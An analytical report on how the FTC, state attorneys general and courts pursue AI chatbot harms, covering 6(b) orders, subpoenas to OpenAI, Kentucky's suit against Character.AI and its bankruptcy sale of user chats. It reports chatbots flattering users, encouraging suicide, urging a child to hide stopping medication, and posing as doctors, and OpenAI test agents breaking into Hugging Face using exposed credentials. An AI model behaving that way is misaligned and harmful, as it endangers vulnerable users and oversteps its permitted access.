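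On January 13, 2026, a lawyer at the law firm Normand, which had sued Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, filed a FOIA request for FTC records on chatbot harm to children, according to Law Street Media. The request covered the agency's communications with Character Technologies and Alphabet, its staff's risk assessments and its consultations with mental health experts. Law Street Media interpreted the request as groundwork for future lawsuits, because such records could help show that companies had foreseen the harm. Companies' lawyers therefore have another reason to answer the FTC's orders cautiously, whatever the agency intends to do with the answers.

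### Whether the FTC can use the answers in a case

DLA Piper says the FTC does not use 6(b) answers in law enforcement, but it cites no rule for this. The firm's AI team includes Michael Atleson, who worked on AI at the FTC for years, so its description of the agency's practice may well be accurate.

The statute does not make that habit binding. Section 21 allows the FTC to disclose relevant information in its own proceedings and in court cases to which it is a party, even if the company has marked the information confidential. This permission covers material collected outside an investigation of possible violations, which includes study answers. Congress wrote a stricter rule in Section 6 for a separate FTC programme that collected financial data for each line of a company's business. Only designated sworn staff could examine a firm's report, and the agency could use the information "only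 for statistical purposes". Congress placed no similar limits on ordinary 6(b) answers.

The FTC's descriptions fit both readings. Its announcement referred to studies "that do not have a specific law enforcement purpose". This explains why the agency collects information but leaves open what it may do with it later. The resolution describes the project under the heading "Nature and Scope of Investigation" and authorises all compulsory process available to the agency. It lists section 20 of the FTC Act, which covers civil investigative demands, among its legal authorities.

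Meador wrote that the Commission should act if the facts, developed through "subsequent and appropriately targeted law enforcement inquiries, if warranted", showed a violation. Holyoak valued 6(b) studies partly because they let the agency "approach its policy and enforcement work in an informed manner".

On Meador's account, FTC staff use the study to learn where to look and a later demand to collect evidence for a case. DLA Piper's statement could therefore be true and still give a company little comfort. If an FTC lawyer reads in a company's answer that its safety team dismissed a contractor's warning in January, the lawyer can send a civil investigative demand for the warning and the emails around it, even if the FTC never uses the original answer in court. National Law Review's *FTC to Launch New Study on Personalized Pricing* (2026) accordingly advises businesses to treat 6(b) orders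 like subpoenas and civil investigative demands.

In September 2026 an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). OpenAI had also received one of the 2025 orders. The spokesperson gave no details, and the two inquiries may be unrelated, but OpenAI's lawyers could not have ruled out a connection when they drafted its answers to that order.

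Companies face penalties for false answers, but they have more freedom in how they label a harm, how hard they press FTC staff to narrow a question, and which documents they withhold as privileged communications with their lawyers. They must list withheld documents in a log detailed enough for staff to assess the privilege claim. The covering letter from the FTC's secretary, Tabor (2025), also invited companies to add any information they considered relevant, but a company had little reason to volunteer an embarrassing near miss that no question covered.

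### A report still to come

By early December 2026, almost fifteen months after the orders, the FTC had not published a report on what it learned. In *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026), Ferguson said in June that the forthcoming report could give lawmakers empirical evidence for debates that had revolved around anecdotes and high-profile incidents. He said the study would also inform the FTC's enforcement strategy, though he signalled a cautious approach at first.

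California's legislature passed a bill on companion chatbots without waiting for the FTC's study. DLA Piper noted that the bill passed on September 11, 2025, the day the FTC announced the study.

Fifteen months is not unusually long for a 6(b) study. The FTC sent orders to social media and video streaming companies about their data practices in December 2020 and published the staff report in September 2024. Its study of partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers took little more than a year at most, since Keith dates the inquiry to 2024 and the FTC (2025) released a staff report on January 17, 2025. But that study covered a handful of large contracts and investments, which are probably easier to summarise than several years of complaints, experiments and safety tests from seven companies.

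Politics can also affect when the FTC publishes findings. One example is its study of personalised pricing, in which sellers use personal data to decide what each customer pays. The FTC authorised the study unanimously in 2024 and published initial findings on January 17, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Ferguson and Holyoak, then in the minority, dissented because staff had not finished gathering and analysing the facts. No final report followed.

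On October 28, 2026, the agency started again with orders to nine companies. According to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026), it complained that the earlier study had questioned consultancies instead of the businesses that set prices, and had "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions". The chatbot orders avoid that mistake because they went directly to the companies that run the products. But Ferguson's objection to publishing early makes the FTC less likely to release partial findings on chatbots before staff finish the study. If the study uncovered a serious fault in a product, families might not hear about it until the full report or a lawsuit.

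### Who is left to read the answers

The U.S. Congress' *Federal Trade Commission Act* (1914) provides for five commissioners, no more than three from one party. President Trump removed the two Democrats, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, before the chatbot vote, according to Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*. Holyoak has since left. Only Ferguson and Meador took part when the agency approved the new pricing study 2–0 in October 2026.

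The Commission keeps its full legal powers when seats are vacant, so two commissioners can validly send a 6(b) order. But vacancies make public disagreement less likely. Outsiders learned from Ferguson's dissent in January 2025 that the pricing findings were preliminary. There is now no commissioner from the other party to say whether the chatbot report is late or whether staff agreed to drop the hardest questions.

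Reviewing the answers also takes varied expertise, because someone has to judge whether a classifier's threshold was reasonable, whether an A/B test could have detected harm, and whether two companies' complaint categories mean the same thing. The two lead staff members named in the FTC's announcement, Alysa Bernstein and Erik Jones, work in the Bureau of Consumer Protection, which brings the agency's consumer cases. The staff report on AI partnerships, by contrast, came from the FTC's Office of Technology. Lawyers in the consumer bureau can readily recognise a broken promise in a company's files, but without engineers they may find it harder to spot a flaw in its safety testing.

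The FTC is taking on more work. The nine companies in the pricing study must answer within 45 days, so their responses should start arriving around mid-December 2026. The agency also received more than 3,700 comments on a proposed policy statement about personalised pricing, and it must run the investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies.

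## Letters and subpoenas from coalitions of attorneys general

State attorneys general began writing to chatbot companies about two weeks before the FTC announced its orders. Their early letters relied on the companies' voluntary cooperation, but in June 2026 New York issued a subpoena.

On August 25, 2025, the National Association of Attorneys General sent the first letter on behalf of 44 attorneys general, led by those of Tennessee, Illinois, North Carolina and South Carolina. They were responding to press investigations of chatbots that held sexually suggestive conversations with minors. According to Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'*, they told thirteen companies that the companies' "immediate access to data about user interactions" made them the first line of defence for children. But they made no specific demands, for that data or anything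 else. 404 Media (2025) quoted their admission that government watchdogs had been too slow to act on social media.

### Two states with leverage over OpenAI

Eleven days later, California's Rob Bonta and Delaware's Kathleen Jennings sent their own letter to OpenAI's board. They had met the company's lawyers in Wilmington that week, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. Attorneys general oversee nonprofits, and these two had a power over OpenAI that most of their colleagues lacked because it began as a Delaware nonprofit and has its headquarters in California. OpenAI wanted to restructure so that it could operate more like an ordinary company, and the two reminded the board that the plan was "subject to review", according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?*. Bonta noted that the review gave OpenAI a reason beyond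 user safety to change ChatGPT, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

Jennings completed her review on October 28, 2025, just over a year after starting it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists what she obtained in return for not objecting. The nonprofit keeps control of the business, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair receives any safety information that the business's directors do. Jennings's office gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

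The list does not include a right to be notified of safety incidents. If ChatGPT harms someone, the company may tell the committee's chair, but Delaware's attorney general would still have to learn of it from the news or by asking. Jennings could probably have pressed for more, since Delaware law makes her the representative of the OpenAI nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity". In any case, few other AI companies need an attorney general's consent for their decisions.

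### The incidents in the December letter

On December 9, 2025, 42 state attorneys general (2025), including several from the territories and the District of Columbia, wrote to thirteen companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". A sycophantic chatbot flatters users or agrees with them to win their approval. They wrote to four of the largest technology companies (Microsoft, Meta, Google and Apple), to the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Perplexity, and to companion app makers such as Character Technologies, Nomi AI and Chai AI. (They counted Luka and its own app Replika as two companies, so the real number is arguably twelve.)

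The attorneys general listed nine kinds of harm and footnoted each one:

| Harm | Source in the footnote |
|---|---|
| Death of a 76-year-old from New Jersey | News agency investigation |
| Death of a 35-year-old from Florida | Local television news |
| Murder-suicide of a 56-year-old from Connecticut and his 83-year-old mother | Local television news |
| Suicide of a 14-year-old from Florida | Federal court order |
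| Suicide of a 16-year-old from California | Public radio |
| Domestic violence | Newspaper |
| Poisoning | Medical case report |
| Hospital admissions for psychosis | Newspaper |
| Other delusional spirals | Newspaper and magazine |

They then described ten types of conversation between chatbots and children. In one, a bot told a child to stop taking prescribed medication and explained how to hide this from the parents. Eight of the ten come from one report on Character.AI by the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action.

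The attorneys general mentioned complaints to their own offices in only part of one sentence of the letter. They wrote that "many of our offices" had received "many similar complaints", but gave no number and described no cases, possibly to protect the families' privacy. Judging by the letter, the 42 offices knew little about chatbot harm beyond what newspapers had reported.

The letter is also a poor record of the incidents. The list gives no dates or model versions, and some cross-references between footnotes seem to be off by two. For example, the footnote for the chatbot's line "Bu, I'm REAL" points to a general report about the future of AI instead of the story about the New Jersey man.

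One source did come from a company: OpenAI's May 2025 account of what it had missed when an update made ChatGPT too sycophantic. In a letter warning that the companies may be breaking the law, the attorneys general cited this account as an admission by developers that such behaviour raises safety concerns. They were entitled to use a public post, but a company lawyer who reads that footnote will be more hesitant to approve a similar one.

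### What the attorneys general asked for

The December letter made sixteen requests. Several would create the kind of record that the attorneys general themselves had lacked:

- a public log of incidents and of what the company did about each one
- a published timeline for responding, for example within 24 hours for high-risk outputs
- published statistics on complaints about sycophancy
- prompt and direct notice to users who had seen potentially harmful outputs
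- independent audits that state and federal regulators could review
- reporting channels and protections for employees and contractors who raise concerns

The attorneys general also asked the companies to let academics and civil society groups test models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. Other requests covered recalls, permanent on-screen warnings, and named executives responsible for safety. They wanted each company to publish a protocol for deciding when to report conversations about violence, drugs or self-harm to the police, mental health professionals or parents.

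None of the sixteen requests would require a company to send incident reports to an attorney general, so the offices would read the public log like everyone else. Journalists and researchers could check the entries, but a company choosing what to publish would probably leave out its most embarrassing near misses.

The definitions would also cause problems. The attorneys general counted as "delusional" any output that is false, is likely to mislead, or makes the chatbot seem human, so getting the capital of Australia wrong would qualify. The request for notice covers only "potentially harmful" outputs, which narrows it, but each company would have to decide what that means.

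TechCrunch compared the request for notice to the way companies handle data breaches, which state laws require them to disclose. The letter does not make this comparison, but it fits in one respect, because people often cannot tell that they have suffered either kind of harm until someone tells them. Notice could therefore help more harmed users realise what happened, which complaint systems can do little to achieve.

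The comparison with data breaches is weak in other respects. A company can look up whose records were stolen in a breach, but after a chatbot fault it has to judge which of millions of conversations caused harm. The notice may also reach the wrong person. In the Utah case, a message about delusional outputs would have gone to the son, who was having a breakdown, rather than to his mother, who complained to the FTC.

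### Who answered by January 16

The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to the sixteen changes by January 16, 2026. In the first responses, OpenAI said it was reviewing the letter and shared the concerns in it, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Perplexity said it led the industry in making AI more accurate. Microsoft, Google and Meta declined to comment.

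No company appears to have published a formal reply, and the attorneys general do not appear to have released any. They had asked the companies to email answers to four named staff members in Pennsylvania and New Jersey and to meet with those two offices. Companies may have replied privately, but outsiders cannot tell which did or whether any agreed to keep an incident log.

It is just as hard to credit the letter with particular changes. In June 2026 OpenAI cited ChatGPT's parental controls as evidence of progress, but Insurance Journal reported that the company had already been talking about them in September 2025.

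xAI's behaviour in January 2026 gives somewhat better evidence that pressure without a subpoena can work. After users made its chatbot Grok produce sexualised images of real people, the company met a group of attorneys general to explain how it was preventing and removing them. Thirty-five attorneys general thanked xAI for the meeting in a letter, then asked how it would delete existing images and deal with the users who had made them, according to Mondaq's *35 State AGs Don't Grok XAI, Issue Letter Of Concern*. Most of the 35 had not announced an investigation.

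California did not join the letter from 35 attorney general offices, but it had opened an investigation. On January 16 it sent xAI a cease and desist letter, described in California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). California's actions gave xAI stronger reasons to cooperate than the 35 offices' request did.

### From letters to subpoenas

An attorney general can write to anyone, but a company has no legal duty to reply. If the attorney general later sues, though, the company will struggle to argue that it did not know about the problem the letter described. A letter can also warn a company to keep evidence that it might otherwise delete.

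On Friday, June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena for a coalition of states. *The Wall Street Journal* saw it, and Lyn (2026), in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*, relays its list of subjects:

- advertising
- user engagement and retention
- the handling of consumer and health data
- activities related to minors and seniors
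- deep learning models
- sycophancy
- company policies

The December letter had centered on minors and sycophancy. The questions about engagement and retention go further, because internal documents on those subjects could show whether OpenAI knew a feature that kept people chatting also harmed some of them. None of the reported items is a request for a list of incidents, although the answers on minors and sycophancy would presumably describe some.

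Press accounts disagree about which states are leading the investigation. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* names New York and California. ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*, citing *The New York Times*, lists New York and Colorado among the leaders. Lyn says 42 states are involved, possibly confusing the investigation with the December letter, while Fortune (2026) refers only to several states. *OpenAI under investigation by coalition of US state attorneys general* (Ghaffary and Larson, 2026) reports that OpenAI would not name the states or describe the request. The investigation is less visible to the public than the attorneys general's earlier letters, which they published in full, although it has more power to obtain information.

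A dispute two months later shows more precisely what a subpoena adds, because both the letter and the subpoena are public. On August 3, 2026, fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026) about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. They took their facts from press reports, Hugging Face's technical account and OpenAI's own blog post. They asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, stop the type of test that had gone wrong and protect employees who reported problems. They also warned that a court could penalise the company for destroying evidence, but they did not ask it to hand over any records or other information.

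The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), issued on August 20, orders OpenAI to answer sixteen requests by September 14. This gives the company 25 days, compared with the 45 that the FTC allows for its studies. OpenAI must describe the test's safety measures, identify everyone involved and hand over all documents about the break-in. It must also hand over the records of any other incident, however long ago, in which an OpenAI model or agent entered a system without permission.

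The person in charge of the response must swear that the search was complete and that the company has withheld nothing except privileged material, which it must list. If OpenAI no longer has a document, it must say what the document contained and what happened to it. The company must also supplement its answers when it finds new information. Read literally, that instruction would cover the records of a later break-in. A single state's subpoena could then, in effect, impose a continuing duty to report one type of incident, though OpenAI would no doubt dispute that reading.

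Alabama's attorney general had also signed the letter asking OpenAI to protect employees who report problems. Alabama's subpoena demands the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test. These names would help investigators find witnesses, and most of the employees probably hoped someone would act on their concerns. But the subpoena does not promise confidentiality, and an engineer considering a blunt warning now knows that writing it may put their name in a state's files.

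Several of the requests quote OpenAI's blog post. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had found and used publicly exposed login details on other services, Alabama demanded everything about those cases. This sequence fits Arnold and Llerena's warning that volunteering information attracts scrutiny. But silence would not have protected OpenAI for long, because Hugging Face had independently detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

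### How the states share an investigation

Each office in a multistate investigation acts under its own statute and keeps its power to demand records. A few lead states usually draft the demands, negotiate with the company and read most of the documents. The others contribute staff or money, follow progress and decide at the end whether to join a settlement or lawsuit. The December letter had a similar structure. Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led it, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, and two of them collected the replies for all 42.

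The offices normally sign a common-interest agreement. Lawyers can lose the legal privilege over a memo by showing it to outsiders, so the agreement records that the offices are working on the same matter and mean to keep their exchanges privileged. Such agreements often require an office to warn the others if someone requests the shared material. The company is not a party, so its lawyers usually negotiate separate confidentiality terms before handing over sensitive files.

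Those terms cannot override state law, which varies. Some consumer protection statutes keep investigative material secret unless the office uses it in court. In other states, the office has to rely on exceptions in the public-records law, such as those for trade secrets or open investigations. The exception for open investigations may lapse when the case closes.

If New York obtained OpenAI's internal tests of sycophancy and sent copies to ten other offices, a journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer could file requests under eleven different public records laws and would need only one to succeed. A careful company will therefore write its answers with the weakest state's confidentiality protection in mind, even if New York's lawyers are trustworthy.

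### Staff and outside lawyers

Few attorneys general have shown that they can assess an AI company's technical records themselves. California is trying to build that ability. Attorney General Bonta told Reuters about a programme for AI oversight, accountability and regulation that will strengthen in-house expertise, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. California's office is not typical, because it is in OpenAI's home state and oversaw the company's restructuring.

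Other offices hire outside lawyers and advisers. Delaware retained independent counsel and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to review OpenAI's restructuring, but its announcement mentions no technical adviser. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 shared the same counsel and filed complaints with long identical passages. Sharing lawyers lets a small state bring a case it could not staff alone, but it also means that eight lawsuits may reflect only one reading of the evidence.

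Alabama's subpoena suggests that the offices still rely on tools built for other cases. Its technical appendix requests dozens of data fields for each document, including blind-copy recipients and appointment reminder times, but has no field for a model's version or an agent's actions. The affidavit form has 2025 printed in the date line. OpenAI must produce databases in their original format, so the office should receive the logs. It would then need someone who can use them to reconstruct an intrusion that lasted several days and, by Hugging Face's count, involved more than 17,000 separate actions by the agent. The subpoena names one assistant attorney general to receive the material and answer questions about its format.

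### One incident, fifty possible receivers

An incident can lead to an investigation even if most states don't pursue it. If each of the fifty state attorney general offices has a 5 percent chance of pursuing a particular incident and decides independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent.

Attorneys general do not decide independently, because they learn of incidents from the same press reports. Press reports prompted the August 2025 letter, supplied most of the incidents in the December letter and provided many of the facts in the letter about Hugging Face. If no journalist or victim makes an incident public, the chance of action falls in all fifty states at once. Having many receivers mainly protects against the risk that some are unwilling to act, and helps much less when none of them knows about the incident.

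Unwillingness to act is a problem, however, though one state can act when others don't. California investigated xAI when most other states had announced nothing, and Alabama demanded documents that the coalition had only asked OpenAI to keep. Political differences between the offices also help. The fifteen attorneys general who wrote about Hugging Face were Republicans, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, while Democrats run the offices in New York and California. A company that had won over one party would still have to deal with the other, which is no longer true at the FTC.

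The drawback is that companies face duplicate inquiries. Mondaq's *AGs Demand XAI Do More To Stop Grok Deepfakes* describes how, within weeks, xAI faced an investigation in Arizona, another in California with a demand to stop, and questions from 35 states. OpenAI had to answer the FTC's 2025 order, then a New York subpoena that covered some of the same topics, and then one from Alabama. Each set of questions used different definitions, so the engineers who understood a fault might have had to describe it three times for three groups of lawyers. The repetition has some value to investigators because inconsistent answers can expose a false one, but only if someone compares them.

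Consumer Sentinel lets many agencies search the same complaints, but the states have no comparable database for documents that companies are compelled to hand over. For example, New York's attorney general may hold OpenAI's research on sycophancy, and Alabama's may hold the company's record of agents escaping from tests. An investigator who suspected that both problems had the same cause would have to know what each office held and persuade both to share it.

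## Character.AI, from state inquiries to bankruptcy

Several states spent about two years investigating Character.AI, an app whose users chat with invented characters. Kentucky sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, in January 2026. The company filed for bankruptcy in October, and by early December it was waiting for a judge's permission to sell the app and its adult users' conversations.

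### What the families knew

On October 22, 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged its chatbots had engaged him in sexual conversations, made him emotionally dependent and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Her complaint drew on his chats, his journal and a police report. Delaware and several other states opened investigations after the lawsuit, according to CoastTV's *Attorney General Jennings joins coalition seeking protections in Character.AI bankruptcy case*.

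Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced an investigation of Character.AI and fourteen other companies in December 2024. Two more families had sued Character Technologies in a Texas federal court earlier that week, and the Center for Humane Technology, a group that advises on such lawsuits, praised Paxton for responding quickly. He relied on two state privacy laws, one of which forbids online services to share or sell a minor's identifying information without a parent's permission and requires them to give parents control over a child's account settings. These laws let Paxton act quickly, but they deal with children's data and only indirectly with what a chatbot tells a child. The public learned that he was questioning the companies but did not see their answers.

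A lawsuit may alert states to a death only long after it happened. Thirteen-year-old Juliana Peralta died by suicide in November 2023, before Setzer's death. When police opened her phone, they found a conversation with a Character.AI chatbot on the screen. Her parents sued in September 2025, twenty-two months after her death.

### Kentucky's complaint and its redactions

Kentucky attorney general Russell Coleman sued Character.AI and its two founders on January 8, 2026. It was the first chatbot harm case from any state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Coleman alleges unfair and deceptive practices, misuse of children's data and violations of privacy law.

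Most of the evidence the public can read in the complaint came from other people's work. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) took the accounts of the two deaths from the parents' lawsuits, and much of the evidence on general risks from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families. The figure of 20 million monthly users came from a statistics website. Coleman also quoted a letter in which Disney demanded the removal of its characters and alleged that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative.

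Journalists and researchers reported tests of the app. A reporter posing as a sixteen-year-old found a chatbot that encouraged extreme dieting, and the app showed a warning only after the harmful exchange. In December 2025 the television programme *60 Minutes* reported that researchers had logged in with a false age and clicked past a suicide-help message to continue chatting. The company had already announced that it was ending open-ended chats for minors. These tests are good evidence that the app could fail in these ways, but they can't show how often it failed with real children.

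The company's records might show that, and Kentucky had obtained some of them. It blacked out all or part of eleven paragraphs in the public version:

| Subject | What the public can still read |
|---|---|
| US user numbers | The company tracked users by platform and age group; the next paragraph is blank |
| Figures "as of March 2025" | Nothing after the date |
| Chat threads between users and chatbots | Some exist, but their number and subject are missing |
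| A user unhappy with their appearance | A chatbot encouraged the user to do something |
| A user's report to the help centre, March 14, 2025 | An automated reply promised to look into it |
| A complaint of June 8, 2025 | A minor submitted it |

The last two entries are incident reports that users sent to the company. A consumer complaint database would contain them only if the users had also sent them to the government.

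Kentucky said in a motion filed with the complaint that some of its facts came from documents the company had produced and marked confidential. State law restricts what the attorney general may disclose from an investigation, and the office had also signed a confidentiality agreement with the company. The public version of the complaint includes information that was already public, so readers could learn little about the app that they couldn't have found in the press or in earlier lawsuits.

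Kentucky also argued for the redactions on practical grounds, saying that witnesses and targets in future investigations "may be reluctant to produce materials without assurances of confidentiality". The state was acknowledging that fear of exposure affects what it receives. But it reserved the right to challenge the redactions and planned to ask the company to accept a version with fewer of them.

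At least one redacted figure seems to have become public later through the bankruptcy case. In October 2026 the states told the bankruptcy court that people had created more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 13, 2025, over 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. The states attributed these numbers to company records cited in Kentucky's complaint, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The public version of that complaint doesn't contain the numbers, so they were probably redacted.

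### Months of talks before the lawsuit

After Kentucky sued, a Character.AI spokesperson said the company had "been in regular communication for months" with Coleman's office and was disappointed that the office had chosen litigation over "our collaborative dialogue", according to WKMS's *Kentucky AG's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth*. The spokesperson also said the company had gone further than the law required by ending open-ended chats for users under 18.

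Kentucky's motion confirms that the company handed over documents under a negotiated agreement, which supports part of this account. The motion doesn't show how willingly the company did so, but it cites a law covering information the office obtains with its investigative powers, which suggests that at least some of the material came in response to a demand.

Kentucky argues that the company's changes were late, voluntary and easy to evade. Coleman alleges that children could still enter a false birthdate and that a feature called Stories still showed minors explicit relationships and violence. The company could also reverse any of these measures at any time. Coleman sought a court order, and Kentucky law allows penalties of up to $25,000 for each violation of such an order. He also sought $2,000 for each wilful violation of the consumer protection law. In a statement that WKMS carried, he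 said his office would hold such companies accountable "before we lose one more loved one".

Kentucky used Character.AI's documents to build its case, and that is the important fact for another AI company's lawyer. The confidentiality agreement restricted who could read the documents, but it did not stop the attorney general's office from suing based on what it read. Limited-use protection like that for pilots would restrict using the documents this way. Announcing safety measures publicly carried a similar risk. When Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would start identifying minors, Coleman treated this as a sign that the company had not known which of its users were children.

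The case is much weaker evidence that cooperation backfires. Nobody outside the talks knows whether the company was candid, what changes it offered, or whether Kentucky had intended to sue from the start. A company that refused to talk might have faced a lawsuit sooner or a harsher one. Other states also investigated Character.AI, but by mid-October 2026 only Kentucky's attorney general had sued, according to the states' bankruptcy notice. Talks that end quietly rarely make the news, so a lawyer who judges by the Kentucky case alone will probably overestimate the risk of cooperating.

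### Other actions, and settlements with families

Pennsylvania acted through its professional licensing system. In May 2026 the Pennsylvania Department of State (2026) and the state's medical board took Character Technologies to court. According to the states' later notice, the board alleged that a character had presented itself as a licensed medical doctor. The consumer groups' complaint of June 2025 had described similar characters. Officials can test such an allegation by using the app, so they may need far fewer of the company's records than Kentucky did.

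North Carolina joined an investigation into possible consumer protection and privacy violations, according to WFAE's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson raises concerns about user data* (2026). Character Technologies had also received one of the FTC's 2025 orders, and authorities in Britain, Italy, Australia and Russia were investigating it.

Character.AI and Google, which had licensed the company's technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits from families, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. By October, Character.AI had preliminary settlements with five of the families, which made its internal documents less likely to come out at a trial.

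### The notice of October 14

On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts and the sale of its assets. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it blamed on legal expenses and the cost of computing power and AI talent, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. It planned to resolve the states' investigations through the bankruptcy, license its technology to Disney for $20 million and find a buyer for the app.

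Bankruptcy generally pauses private lawsuits against a company. Governments can continue cases that enforce consumer protection law, but they usually have to collect any money through the bankruptcy process, as other creditors do. A large penalty is therefore worth less against a bankrupt company, but conditions on a sale can still affect how the app treats its users.

Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia submitted a notice to the court. They were neither suing nor formally objecting to a sale. They wanted potential buyers to know about the unresolved problems, and cited "the speed at which bankruptcy cases progress", as National Law Review reports. Their investigations, they wrote, had found possible violations of several kinds:

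- chatbots posing as licensed professionals
- minors' exposure to sexual and violent content and to self-harm
- inadequate checks on users' ages
- false or misleading claims about the product's safety
- failure to comply with state privacy laws

These are the states' conclusions about *possible* violations, and the public has seen little of the evidence behind them. The states tried and failed to agree on terms with the company before it went bankrupt. At the first hearing, the states' lawyer, Abigail Ryan, told the judge that they were still negotiating a settlement. The company did not mention an agreement with the states when it announced the sale in December.

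The states set nine conditions for any buyer. They wanted age checks that rely on more than a declared birthdate, limits on minors' open-ended chats, safeguards for users in crisis, and the removal of characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers. They also asked that all users get a chance to delete their data before a sale, and that the buyer train models on chats only as far as users or parents had validly agreed. None of the nine, as Bot Mutiny lists them, would require a buyer to preserve records of past incidents or report new ones to the states.

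### Why the chats are valuable and dangerous

The chat histories are part of what a buyer would be paying for, because a user who has talked to the same character for two years will probably leave if the character loses that history. The company therefore presents the transfer as a way for people to keep their characters and conversations.

The same histories contain accounts of eating disorders, suicidal thoughts and sexual conversations. Removing names might not protect the people who wrote them, because the text may describe their jobs, homes and locations in enough detail to identify them. The states argued that this could make traditional anonymisation methods impossible. In their November objection, they added that each chat was linked to a profile and to metadata such as IP addresses. The assets for sale also included risk scores the company had assigned to users it had flagged.

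The states made little progress at first. On November 4 the court approved rules for the sale, after the judge indicated he would overrule the states' objections. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reports that the company's 48-page model contract, filed the next day, contained none of the nine conditions. The contract also excluded attorneys general's investigations from its definition of a "material adverse effect", meaning a serious problem on the seller's side. A buyer would find it hard to back out because of those investigations.

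The court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent reviewer who recommends safeguards before a sale, according to Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*.

On November 20 the states, now a coalition of 42 attorneys general that included Kentucky's, formally objected to the sale of user data. The leading bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed on November 13, the day before Character.AI selected it. Its contract did not name its owners or require it to honour existing privacy policies or deletion requests after the sale, according to the states' filing, which Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) summarises. KALW's *Bonta, others, sue to stop AI company from selling private conversations* (2026) reports that the judge nonetheless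 approved the company as lead bidder in late November.

Smirks and Pangs then won the auction. It is paying $24.7 million in cash and is backed by the venture fund Octave, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. With other consideration, its bid is worth more than $32 million. Disney won its $20 million licence. The judge still had to approve both deals, at a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete them around December 31.

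The company promised in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The attorneys general had asked the court to exclude at least children's chats, so their objection may have contributed to this promise, although the company did not credit them.

The promise protects only children whom the company recognises as children. The states think the company probably misclassified a significant amount of minors' data as adult data between 2022 and 2025. The fourteen-year-old in the earlier hypothetical, who signed up as nineteen, could have her diet conversations sold with the adults' chats. Subtracting the declared minors from the March 2025 total leaves about 19.5 million US accounts. If one in twenty of those belonged to a child with a false birthdate, nearly a million children's accounts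 could go to the buyer. The company's newer age checks should identify some of them, but nobody outside the company knows how many.

The coalition also represents only residents of its members' states. In the Delaware case, it therefore does not represent users in developing economies, which account for 55 percent of the app's downloads, according to Infobae.

### What happens to the evidence

When an AI company fails, the records that could explain its incidents may be sold, or the company may stop paying to keep them. The buyer of Character.AI is to receive the models and the adult chats. To find out why a chatbot encouraged a child's suicidal thoughts in 2023, an investigator would ideally test the version the child used, but a new owner may have no commercial reason to keep old versions running.

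The company's announcement did not say whether it would delete the excluded children's accounts or who would keep them after the sale. These accounts may contain the best evidence for the states' allegations about minors. A company in litigation generally has to preserve relevant evidence even when bankrupt, but someone must pay for the storage and know which records matter.

Privacy protections can also destroy evidence, since a user who deletes a conversation about self-harm to keep it from the buyer also deletes the record of how the chatbot responded. The states' request for a chance to delete data made sense for users who had never expected a stranger to own their chats. A court could serve both aims by ordering that conversations relevant to the investigations be copied and sealed before deletions began, though the government or the court would then hold some users' most painful messages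 against their wishes.

The people who can explain the records are leaving too. Disney hired most of the company's employees in September 2026 and initially let them keep working on Character.AI during the bankruptcy. Under its proposed contract, Smirks and Pangs had to hire only one person, Character.AI's top lawyer, according to IBTimes UK's account of the states' objection. Investigators can still question former employees, but someone who left months ago may no longer have access to the logs or remember why a filter failed.

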